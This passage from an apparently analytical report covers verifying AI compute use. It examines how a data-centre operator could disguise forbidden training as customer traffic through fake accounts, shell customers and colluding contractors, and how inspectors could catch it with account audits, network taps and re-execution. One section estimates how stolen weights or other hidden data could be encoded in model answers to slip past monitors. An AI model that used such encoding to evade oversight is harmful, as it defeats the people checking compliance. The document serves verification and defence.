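The 3% in the example is an assumption, and an agreement could raise the real figure, for example by giving more weight to sales through an independent marketplace that charges a commission. Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic paid cloud companies about 16 cents for every dollar of sales through their marketplaces in 2025. At that rate, $100 million in false sales would cost $16 million, and hiding the 10,000 chips for a month would cost about $3.5 million.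 But an operator that owned the marketplace would pay the commission to itself.

Taxes on profits may not make false sales expensive, because the operator's payment to its "supplier" is an expense that can offset the revenue. Luckin's inquiry found 1.34 billion yuan in false costs, about 63% of the false revenue. Luckin wanted its business to look healthier to investors, so it had a reason to keep false costs below false revenue. An operator that only wanted to explain why its chips were busy could match expenses to sales exactly, leaving no added profit to tax.

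The inspector needs to examine the operator's outgoing payments as well as its incoming ones. A company that is both a supplier and a customer deserves attention, as does a customer whose income comes mostly from one of the operator's suppliers. The second kind of link does not appear in the operator's accounts, so finding it may require the customer's or supplier's bank records. Examining those records is a considerable intrusion on companies that may have done nothing wrong, although confidential matching of payer lists could reduce it.

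Financial auditors already look for related parties, such as a company's owners, its directors and their close families, and the businesses they control. The PCAOB's standard AS 2410 requires the auditor to test whether the company's own list of related parties is accurate and complete, which might mean comparing it with company registers, contracts and board minutes. An inspector could check an operator's customers for related parties in the same way, and also look for shared addresses or bank accounts.

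A colluding customer, such as a contractor who writes prompts for a fee, may have no such tie. *AS 2310* is more useful here because it tells auditors to consider how objective a third party is before relying on its answer, and to consider confirming the terms of unusual transactions, including any undisclosed side agreements. An inspector could ask customers in writing whether the operator, or anyone acting for it, has paid them, refunded them or told them what to send. An accomplice can lie, but investigators could then try to prove that the written answer was false, and employees who knew it was false could report it.

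Needing many accomplices may be a bigger obstacle to the operator than the fees. To spend $100 million in a year, it could use ten shell companies spending $10 million each, or a thousand spending $100,000 each. Anthropic's share prospectus gives an idea of how many real customers of each size the shells could hide among. At the end of September 2026, the company had about 250 customers that had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, and more than 11,900 that had each brought in at least $100,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Inspectors could check each of the 250 for staff, premises, a trading history and other suppliers, so ten large shells would be at serious risk of being found. A thousand small shells would each attract less attention, but the operator would need people to register them, open their bank accounts and keep quiet.

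A clean financial audit would not be enough for the inspector, because auditors look for material misstatements, meaning ones large enough to affect an investor's decisions. The $21.6 million needed to disguise 10,000 chips for a month would be 0.13% of Anthropic's $16.29 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, a very small error for a company's accounts. Luckin's false sales were far larger relative to its revenue, and they still continued for about ten months. The inspector would need a separate examination, for which states set the threshold in chip-hours instead of money.

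### Payments that do not follow use

The insurance firm pays for every token. Other ways of selling AI weaken or remove the link between payment and use.

Of the four records, only the usage record exists for free users, and the operator writes it. If free users account for 30% of the tokens at a site, payment records can help verify at most the other 70%.

With a flat subscription, a customer pays the same for one question a month as for a thousand. The operator could therefore log its own requests under the names of subscribers who rarely use the service. The subscriber, bank account and payment would all be real and the amount correct, so only the subscriber could notice, if someone asked about their usage. Reuters reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue included $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage, so about 83% came from sales where the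 bill should depend on usage. These customers' share of computation may be quite different, because a heavy subscriber can use far more than an average one for the same price.

A company might buy $50,000 of prepaid credits in January and spend them in August, or never, so the inspector has to follow the balance as well as the payment. The operator keeps the record of that balance. Luckin had similar control over its coupons, because once somebody had bought them, the company decided when to record an order. An AI operator could likewise charge its own requests to credits that were about to expire, and a customer who had forgotten about them would be unlikely to object. Requiring operators to send customers a statement each time credits are used would at least give customers a chance to notice.

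When an operator sells through a reseller, the reseller holds the users' payment records. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive*. For these sales, Anthropic's bank would therefore confirm payments from the three cloud companies, but not from their customers.

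Sales through a marketplace can help the inspector, because the marketplace holds a second set of records that the AI company can't alter. They help much less if the marketplace's owner also runs the data centre. For example, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes Rainier, a data-centre campus that Amazon has built for training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon would be the operator there under an inspection agreement. If the inspector asked Amazon's marketplace to confirm that the customers are real, Amazon would be confirming its own claim, so the inspector would have to check with the marketplace's customers and their banks.

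Prospectuses can help an inspector plan such checks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned share sale, is a public example. Financial Express reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September 2026, and that the five largest together accounted for about 25%. An inspector who confirmed the contracts with those five customers would therefore cover about a quarter of the revenue. However, the filing is the company's own account, and its cover states that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy.

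Related-party sales are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The 48% is revenue from sales *through* these three companies, and most of those sales may be to unconnected businesses, so it does not measure what the three buy for themselves. An inspector would need to separate the companies' own purchases from sales to other businesses, and then ask whether the investor wanted the answers it bought or was returning money to a company it partly owns.

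Money can circulate between companies for ordinary reasons. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, and Amazon sells access to Claude. This resembles the circular payments described above, but outside customers also spend their own money because they want Claude's answers. Investment terms can also reward high sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Such terms give an AI company a commercial reason to report more customers and the investor a reason to check that those customers exist.

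Payments for computing power are even weaker evidence, because they may not depend on use. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less. It would owe the same minimum whether the chips were answering users, generating rollouts or idle. So a year of these payments would give an inspector little evidence that Amazon's chips were serving an outside customer, even though the payments would be real and Anthropic, which Amazon does not control, would confirm them.

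## Account audits and confirmation by users

In an account audit, an inspector picks some of the operator's customers at random and contacts each one to confirm that it exists and sent the requests attributed to it in the log. The inspector can also ask what the account was for, even where the payment doesn't vary with use. Financial auditors already sample accounts and write to customers, but nobody appears to have published a trial of the method on AI traffic, so what follows is a proposal.

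### The steps of an audit

Suppose the inspector audits the month of March.

1. The operator freezes the account list. It sends the inspector a commitment to a list of every account active in March, with the chip-hours each one used. The chip-hours have to add up to the total that the operator declared as serving.
2. The inspector draws a sample. Each side contributes a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the draw.
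3. The inspector checks the identity of each account holder, using a company register for a firm and an identity document or bank record for a person.
4. The inspector contacts the holder through a channel that the operator doesn't control.
5. The inspector asks what the holder used the account for and how much, then compares the answer with the log.

Without the freeze, an operator that learned which accounts were in the sample could move its own requests out of them and into others.

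The inspector needs to contact users through a channel the operator doesn't control, because the phone number in an account record may ring on the operator's own premises. For the insurance firm in the earlier example, the inspector could look up the switchboard number independently and ask for whoever runs the claims software. Private individuals are harder to reach. The bank that issued a customer's card or the network that supplied a phone number might forward a message, but a free user who gave only a throwaway email address may be unreachable.

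The inspector should ask customers how many requests they made instead of telling them the logged number, because a busy customer may simply agree with it. Auditors use blank confirmation forms for the same reason. A firm can count its requests day by day from its own software's records. A private user might say "a few times a week, mostly for essays", which fits a log of 30 requests but not one of 9,000. Comparing the customer's answer with the log is the main defence against an operator that hides its own requests in the accounts of real subscribers who rarely log in. It works poorly for requests made by software agents, because the customer never sees them.

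The inspector can also ask customers how they used the model's answers. An insurance firm, for example, can show the summaries in its claims files. To pass this check, a shell company acting for the operator would need staff and some product that uses the answers, which makes the deception more expensive but still possible.

Honest customers will get some answers wrong because they forget, they share passwords with colleagues, and the person who set up the account may have left. An inspector could learn how often honest answers disagree with an accurate log by first asking the same questions of customers known to be genuine.

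### How many accounts to check

If a share *f* of the accounts is false, a random draw picks a genuine one with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws all pick genuine ones with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a given confidence of drawing at least one false account, the inspector needs

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *f*),

rounded up. At 95% confidence, that is 59 accounts if 5% are false and 299 if 1% are false. The size of the customer list hardly affects the answer as long as the list is much longer than the sample, so a service with a hundred million users needs no larger sample than one with a hundred thousand.

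The formula gives the chance of drawing a false account, but the inspector still has to recognise it. If the checks expose only half of the false accounts drawn, a 5% share of false accounts is as hard to detect as a 2.5% share would be with perfect checks, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 119. An accomplice who answers the phone convincingly lowers the detection rate further, and if the checks never expose a false account, a larger sample doesn't help.

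The inspector should sample accounts in proportion to the compute they use, because usage differs enormously between customers. This can be done by picking chip-hours at random from the log and auditing the account that used each one. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and the operator runs its own requests through 100 of them, which consume 20% of the compute. Each draw then has a 20% chance of selecting one of these 100 accounts, and 14 draws are enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one. If every account were equally likely to be picked, a sample of 59 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Financial auditors use the same method with money, called monetary-unit sampling.

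With this weighting, *f* becomes the share of compute that is false, and spreading the requests over more false accounts doesn't lower the chance that the inspector draws one. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, 2,000 of them misdeclared, the inspector would need 149 draws if the operator declared the whole site as serving. Spreading still helps the operator, because each false account becomes small enough to pass for a private person who doesn't answer messages. An agreement could require heavy users to accept, as a condition of service, that an inspector may contact them.

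Repeated small audits make persistent cheating risky. If 1% of compute is false, one audit of 59 draws has only about a 45% chance of sampling any of it. Over a year, monthly audits add up to 708 draws, and the chance that all of them miss is below 0.1%. By then, though, the operator has had months to use the output.

### The invented customers of Frank

False customer records misled JPMorgan Chase when it bought Frank, a start-up that helped students apply for financial aid, for $175 million in 2021. The bank believed that Frank served more than 4 million students. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, had made the false records, and the judge at her sentencing found that the company had fewer than 300,000 customers, according to AP's *Charlie Javice sentenced to 7 years in prison for fraudulent $175M sale* (2025).

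The bank discovered the fraud when it tried to sell its own products to the students. It sent marketing emails to 400,000 of them, and about 70% bounced (Fortune, 2025). The bank's investigation found that Javice had paid a data science professor $18,000 to create fake customer data. If that fee covered the whole gap between the real and claimed numbers of students, each invented student cost about half a cent.

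A jury convicted Javice and her co-defendant, Olivier Amar, in March 2025. That September, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that she had been sentenced to 85 months in prison. Amar received 68 months. The judge later rejected their request for a new trial, and Javice has appealed, according to Finance News Network's *Judge Rejects Javice’s Bid to Overturn Fraud*.

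At least 92% of the claimed customers did not exist, so a random sample of two would have had a better than 99% chance of including an invented one, but the buyer had no direct contact with the customers before the purchase. Delivery of a message is also weak evidence that the recipient is a real customer. If the 400,000 names were typical of the list, the share of bounced emails was well below the share of invented customers, so many messages must have reached working addresses whose owners had never used Frank. An inspector therefore needs a substantive reply.

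An AI operator could register working mailboxes for invented customers and have its staff send confirmations from them, so the inspector has to find each customer's address independently.

### One operator posing as many customers

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this in peer-to-peer networks, where computers that don't know each other share work or storage. He proved that a stranger can always present more than one identity if no trusted authority vouches for identities, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

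The proof starts from the observation that two strangers can show they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A network might ask every participant to solve a hard puzzle within a minute. If the attacker has *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant, it can solve *ρ* puzzles and pass as *ρ* participants. The network must also send the puzzles to everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

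Vouching also fails, because if a network admits anyone whom *q* existing members recommend, *q* dishonest members can admit as many invented identities as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can get about *C*/*q* identities recommended if the network's *C* honest members test newcomers at different times. The attacker divides those members into groups of *q* and presents a different identity to each group.

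The result is especially discouraging for an inspector of data centres, because the suspected operator owns thousands of the fastest chips in the world. If a laptop can pass a computational test, the operator can pass it many thousands of times. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review of 90 papers, counted some eleven approaches but found no general solution. The inspector needs somebody outside the operator's control who knows which customers are distinct and real.

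Banks already collect this information under know-your-customer rules, which require them to identify whoever opens an account. Several proposals would extend these rules to computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and record how much computation each one uses. Its case study was a US executive order, since withdrawn, that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also lists identity checks on buyers as one way to trace the use of computing power.

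These proposals don't transfer easily to account audits. Heim and colleagues cover customers who rent chips for work costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They exclude services that offer ready-made models, but the users of those services are the people an account audit needs to identify. Their scheme also relies on the cloud company to check customers, whereas the cloud company under inspection may be inventing them. The inspector would use the company's files to learn whom to look for, and a bank, phone company or identity service would have to confirm those identities.

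Even a perfect identity check shows only that a user exists, which is the first of the three tests for an external user. A shell company would pass because it has a registration number and a director with a valid passport. A contractor whom the operator pays to write prompts would pass without any deception.

Proof-of-personhood schemes have the narrower aim of letting each person register only once. World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises. Such a scheme would stop an operator from registering one employee as ten thousand subscribers, and cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials that would let users prove they had registered without giving their names. But people can sell or lend their credentials, and an operator could pay them to do so. The schemes also do little to verify companies, whose software may account for much of a service's compute. And a state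 that issues the identities and wants the operator to succeed can issue as many as the operator needs.

### Real outsiders behind false accounts

Even an honest operator will have false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

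Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the technology company Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

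These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

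If the claim is accurate, it complicates the audit. Rival laboratories count as real external users, but an inspector who sampled one of their accounts would find a false name, a disposable email address and no one to interview, just as with an account faked by the operator.

A dishonest operator could blame its own false accounts on a foreign laboratory. This would be hard to disprove, since most of the technical evidence is on the operator's machines. An inspector could give the explanation more weight if the operator had reported and blocked the accounts before the audit, or if a second company had independently noticed the fraud. Otherwise, the chip-hours used by those accounts should remain unverified. Treating every false account as a violation would punish honest operators that had been defrauded.

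Anthropic's figures also suggest that an operator would need few accounts. Alibaba's peak works out at roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. At that rate, about 314 accounts could carry the eight million answers from the earlier example in a month. Sampling by compute would have a fair chance of finding accounts that busy, but sampling all accounts equally would almost certainly miss them.

Stolen credentials also cause false alarms. According to Anthropic, resellers often use stolen API keys, the passwords a company's software uses to identify itself to the service. An inspector who contacted the key's owner would reach a real company that truthfully denied sending the requests, even though the operator had logged them correctly.

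The September report includes a case involving Moonshot, which sells access to its own Kimi models. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If inspectors had audited both companies, they would have found genuine questions in Anthropic's log from people who would have denied ever using Claude. Moonshot's customers would have confirmed every request, with no way of knowing that Moonshot's own chips had not processed those requests and were free for other work. Re-execution could have caught the substitution, because the Kimi model would not have reproduced Claude's answers.

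### Evidence that users hold

Digital signatures could give customers records that the operator can't alter, which would make audits less dependent on customers' memory in interviews and on the operator's logs. A customer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

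If a customer such as an insurance firm signed each request with a key that the operator didn't have, the operator could not add fake requests to the firm's account. Each signed request would also need to include a date and a serial number, so that the operator could not pass off copies of it as new requests. Today's API keys don't offer this protection, because the operator sees the key with every request and could attach it to fake ones. A log entry that contains the key is therefore not proof to a third party that the customer sent the request.

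One successful interview would cover the whole account for the inspector. Once the firm had confirmed its public key through an independent channel, the signatures would tie all 1.2 million of its March requests to whoever held the private key. The signatures would take up about 77 megabytes at 64 bytes each, the size of a common type of signature.

An operator can generate keys for people who don't exist, so signatures don't help with invented customers unless someone else links each key to an identity. Even then, a colluding customer will sign whatever the operator sends. Chatbot users usually type into an app written by the operator, and if that app holds the private key, it can sign without the user's approval. The key would have to sit in hardware that the operator doesn't program, much as phones store website passkeys.

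With each answer, the operator can also send the customer a signed receipt containing a fingerprint of the request and the answer, the model's name, the time and the number of tokens. If a request is later missing from the log, or has a different answer there, the customer can produce a receipt signed by the operator that contradicts the log. Receipts therefore guard against omissions and changes, while signed requests guard against additions to a genuine customer's account. Neither requires new cryptography, but operators would have to change their services, and enough customers would have to keep the receipts.

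Customers can provide some evidence without the operator's cooperation. For example, a customer might want to prove that their account's usage page showed 212 requests in March when the log given to the inspector shows 40,000. A screenshot is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted connection isn't proof on its own either, because the browser and the website share the keys that protect the page's content, so the customer could have forged the website's responses.

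TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol from researchers at Cornell University, solve this by involving a third party, here the inspector, while the connection is open. The customer and the inspector each hold a share of the customer's keys and encrypt the traffic together without revealing their shares to each other. Neither can forge the website's reply alone, and the connection looks like an ordinary visitor's to the website. The customer can then prove that the page contained the number 212 while keeping the rest hidden. Developers built both systems for other purposes, such as proving a bank balance, and using them in an inspection would be new.

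A proof of this kind establishes what the operator's website sent to someone, but not whether the information was true. The customer has to arrange the proof during the visit, so it can't cover earlier conversations. It is useful for settling a dispute between an honest customer and a dishonest operator, but a fake customer controlled by the operator could produce equally valid proofs.

### Test requests

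The inspector can also send test requests from an ordinary-looking account and later look for them in the log. The inspector knows exactly what it asked, when, and what came back, so this check doesn't depend on users remembering their requests.

A test request missing from the log would mean that some chips were answering customers without a record, perhaps at an undeclared site. By the earlier formula, if the operator omits 1% of requests, 299 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. A logged answer that differs from the one the inspector received would point to substitution of the kind Anthropic describes at Moonshot. An entry that records 50,000 tokens for a request whose answer took 400 would need an explanation, though hidden reasoning can account for some of the difference.

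Test accounts are useful only if the operator cannot recognise them, since it could log suspected test accounts carefully and treat everyone else differently. The accounts therefore need varied payment methods, locations and habits, and their requests have to resemble those of real customers. Strict identity checks make this harder because an inspector using an assumed name is also registering a false account. An agreement that prevented all false registration would also block inspectors, unless banks or identity services agreed to supply cover identities.

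The inspector also can't learn from test requests who wrote the rest of the log. Suppose customers sent six million of the log's ten million entries and the operator wrote the other four million. The inspector sends a thousand test requests and finds them all in the log, with the right times and answers. It would have gotten the same result if the operator had written none of the entries.

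## Inspecting a sample of requests and responses

The inspector can learn about the rest of the log by drawing a random sample, re-running each sampled request to check whether the log is accurate, and reading the text for signs that the operator was producing training material. Researchers have built and tested parts of the re-running step.

### One request from capture to verdict

Cankaya's working paper describes the whole process, though it is a draft design and nobody has built the complete system.

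Suppose the insurance firm's software sends a model a claim to summarise. The request travels over a cable into a group of a few hundred chips. A network tap on that cable copies the passing traffic. The tap can't distinguish the request from the rest of the stream, such as other customers' traffic, file transfers and engineers' remote logins. It cuts the stream into groups of packets, computes a commitment to each group and sends only the commitments to the inspector and the operator, who both note when they arrive. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because somebody could hide information in their last digits.

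The operator recomputes the commitments from its own readable copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator also writes a manifest, an index whose entries are unverified until the inspector checks them. For example, an entry might list commitments 5,001 to 5,040 as containing the answer to request 812.

Weeks later, the inspector happens to pick those commitments and issues a challenge. The operator must bring the matching text, the manifest entries and the technical settings into an isolated environment at the data centre. Computers belonging to each side and to a third party reassemble the packets and recompute the commitments. If the operator had changed even one comma of the stored claim, the recomputed commitments would not match the originals.

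The inspector next re-executes the sampled request. It may have to use fast chips that it doesn't trust, so its own small computer gives those chips the prompt and settings but withholds the recorded answer, which a tampered chip could otherwise copy. Screening software also checks the request and the answer against the agreement's rules. The computers must produce the same verdict before it can leave the environment, and the verdict normally reveals little more than that the sample passed.

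If the text is missing or doesn't match its commitment, the operator fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, since the operator may have lied about the workload or the equipment may have malfunctioned. They also have to investigate if the computers produce different results from each other.

The sampling formula from account audits applies here too. If 3,000 sampled requests all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests would fail. Samples of that size are realistic because computers can check the requests, whereas checking each account in an audit may require a phone call.

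### Two related designs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers only how to capture evidence and leaves re-execution and compliance checks to others. The device it proposes would sit at the edge of the data centre, where all outside traffic passes. It would also rewrite spare fields in packet headers and even out the packets' timing, so that the operator couldn't use either to send hidden messages.

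The paper assumes that the traffic serves external customers. That simplification is reasonable for working out how much equipment a site needs, but an inspector checking whether the customers are real can't rely on it.

The device's commitments also cover packet contents but not connection details, which the operator doesn't have to store. An inspector could therefore recover the text of a request years later without learning which network address it came from. An agreement could require taps to record headers too, but Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that this would roughly triple the inspector's storage needs. Even then, a tap placed behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic might record the gateway's address instead of the customer's.

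*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes measuring how much of an output a permitted computation can explain. All traffic passes through an inspector's device that records commitments. The inspector picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token predicted with probability *p* leaves −log₂ *p* bits unexplained. If a re-run predicts each token with 99% probability, a 1,000-token answer has about 14 unexplained bits, enough to hide two characters of text. At 50%, it has 1,000. The proposal outlines a plan for a prototype.

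This limit matters if the operator wants to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who hides stolen model weights in the model's answers. Using its results, the fingerprinting paper estimates that an attacker could still hide about 0.1 bits per token when re-execution tolerates small mismatches. At that paper's assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could leak 2 megabits per second if the operator controlled every answer. Smuggling out the 160 gigabytes of rollouts would take about a week.

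An operator with invented customers can declare its rollouts as answers and send them out openly, so it doesn't need to hide them. A permitted model will predict these answers perfectly because a permitted model wrote them.

### What researchers have built and measured

Network taps are common in other fields. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange has used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to capture trading traffic. For an AI data centre, Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to the outside world would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5%. Pilots have yet to confirm these estimates.

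The fingerprinting device exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. By the paper's upper estimate, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits per second, some 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware is far faster than a Python program, and commercial taps already run at up to 400 gigabits per second, but according to the paper, its proposed combination of parts still needs testing. Storing a year of the site's outgoing traffic would take at most 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The real figure could be far lower, because the estimate includes about 200 bytes of packaging for every token.

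Re-execution has had the most thorough testing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes software that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how AI chips round numbers. For the model Qwen3-4B, the software exactly reproduced the results of four types of NVIDIA chip for one of the two main parts of each layer. For the other, more complicated part, all 71 million intermediate values matched at a length of 4,000 tokens.

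The software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Encouragingly, several of these models gave identical results when run repeatedly on the same chips. Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because part of its software added numbers in an unpredictable order. An agreement might have to prohibit such software.

The paper also estimates how many high-end server processors it would take to check 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The answer is about three, or at least 30 after allowing for the overhead of imitating the chips. For 32,000 sequences a day of 100,000 tokens each, the same method gives nearly 3,000 processors. That is still small next to a large data centre, but software agents often work with long sequences.

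If 0.1% of entries are false and they are scattered at random, checking 3,200 sequences should give a 96% chance of finding one. However, the estimate assumes that the inspector draws these sequences as 50 batches of 64. If the operator grouped its false entries into their own batches, 50 draws would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. The inspector could avoid this by drawing single requests from 3,200 different batches. In the paper's tests, the number of requests in a batch could affect an answer, but the content of the other requests never did, so the inspector should be able to fill the rest of the batch with dummy text when rerunning a request.

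Reproducing a response exactly requires detailed knowledge of the operator's equipment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that allows small mismatches. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. When the researchers re-ran a prompt with the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Unusually large or frequent mismatches suggest that the provider ran something else.

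They tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. From 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When honest providers of the largest model used different types of chip, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers.

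Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove that a model produced an answer without showing the inspector the model or the prompt, but they are slow. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes one proof per answer, since a model can process finished text in a single pass. On that basis, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. This calculation is for a fairly small model, and a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't reproduce the chips' rounding.

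*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) presents a method that cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only part of the calculation. The operator commits to every intermediate value, and the inspector follows a random path from the answer back to the prompt, checking the arithmetic at each step. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method detected the use of a model that behaved very differently from the declared one. It offers less protection against a similar model and reveals some of the intermediate values.

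### What a matching answer proves

Suppose re-running the insurance firm's request reproduces the recorded answer exactly. The inspector then knows that the request and answer crossed the cable at about the recorded time, and that *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *x* is the prompt, *f* is the declared model with its settings, and *y* is the answer.

The sender doesn't appear in this equation. If the operator replaces the firm's name in the account record with an invented one, *x* and *y* stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues list what a provider has to get right: the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. A provider can get all of these right and still record a false customer name. More accurate re-execution wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the same equation more precisely.

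The tap makes inventing requests a little harder. The operator can't add half a million programming exercises to the log afterwards, because no commitments would match them. It has to send them through the cable, but it can do so from an office across the street or a rented server abroad. Requiring signatures, as discussed earlier, would at least tie each request to the holder of a key.

Re-execution also doesn't show how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could exaggerate this work by claiming to have run a job more often than it did, declaring code that includes calculations the operator never carries out, or choosing requests whose answers it can predict with little compute. They consider the unused calculations the hardest to deal with.

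Invented customers would make such exaggeration easy. Suppose 10,000 of them send the same question with the same seed. The operator can compute the answer once and send out 10,000 copies, since the answer is the same each time. Every copy passes re-execution, while the chips that supposedly wrote the other 9,999 are free for a forbidden training run. A search for duplicates would expose this crude version, but the example shows that self-generated requests can serve as cover for training even if nobody trains on the answers.

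### Signs of rollouts in the text

The text of a request may still suggest why somebody sent it. Cankaya's design could run any screening program the two sides agree on, including an AI model that reads the sample and reports a verdict. The program could look for features common in reinforcement learning.

One such feature is many answers to the same prompt, since the production systems described earlier usually generate 16 answers per task. But a hospital might also ask a question about drug doses 16 times to check whether the model's advice is consistent.

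Repetition is easy to miss in a random sample. Suppose a month's log has 100 million entries, including the eight million rollouts from the earlier example. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 240 rollouts, but the chance that at least two of them answer the same exercise is only about 5%, so the inspector would most likely see 240 unrelated programming questions.

To notice the repetition, the inspector would have to search the whole log for each sampled prompt. The tap's commitments don't allow this, because they cover arbitrary slices of traffic. The operator would have to supply a separate list of prompt fingerprints, with identical fingerprints for identical prompts. The operator could defeat the search by changing a few words in each copy, which probably wouldn't make the rollouts much less useful.

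Another sign of rollouts is a task that a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. But a tutoring company whose pupils work through a textbook would also send many of these. Some rollouts use tasks that a program can't score, such as writing an essay or giving advice, because a second model can score the responses.

Rollouts may also end without any follow-up, whereas a person often asks for a correction or changes the subject. A missing follow-up is only weak evidence of a rollout, though, because the insurance firm's software sends 1.2 million requests a month and never replies to a summary. Rollouts for software agents can also run to many turns, and an operator could have a second model play the customer and write replies.

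Even all three signs together would not be conclusive, because a company deciding which model to buy could run 500 programming tests 16 times each, score the answers automatically and never follow up. The main difference is scale, since the company would send 8,000 requests and the operator in the example needs eight million. The operator could divide its requests among 1,000 invented companies so that each looked like a careful buyer, but the inspector could reasonably ask why 1,000 companies were all testing the same model in the same month.

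Rival laboratories that buy answers as training material are real external users, but their traffic would show the same signs. The text is therefore more useful for choosing which accounts to audit than for deciding whether an account belongs to a real external user. The auditor can also use it to ask the account holder specific questions, such as what the company did with the 16 answers.

### Prompts written by models

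An operator that needs millions of varied prompts would probably have a model write them. The inspector could try to detect this with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. But whether a person or a model wrote a prompt is a different question from whose purpose it serves:

| | Serves a customer | Serves the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A student asks for help with a proof | A contractor writes prompts for a fee |
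| A model wrote it | An agent updates a customer's program | A simulated customer asks for a recipe |

Even a perfect authorship classifier would flag the agent and miss the contractor. It would also miss prompts that real customers wrote last year and the operator resends under new names. The inspector could find exact copies by comparing the new log with old ones.

The classifier's error rates would depend on the traffic. A prompt with "fix this" and 300 lines of code contains almost no evidence of who typed the two words. Results from chat conversations might not apply to a service used mostly by programmers, so the inspector would need to measure the rates at each service. The genuine examples could come from customers who have passed an account audit. For the self-generated examples, the inspector would have to guess how the operator writes its prompts.

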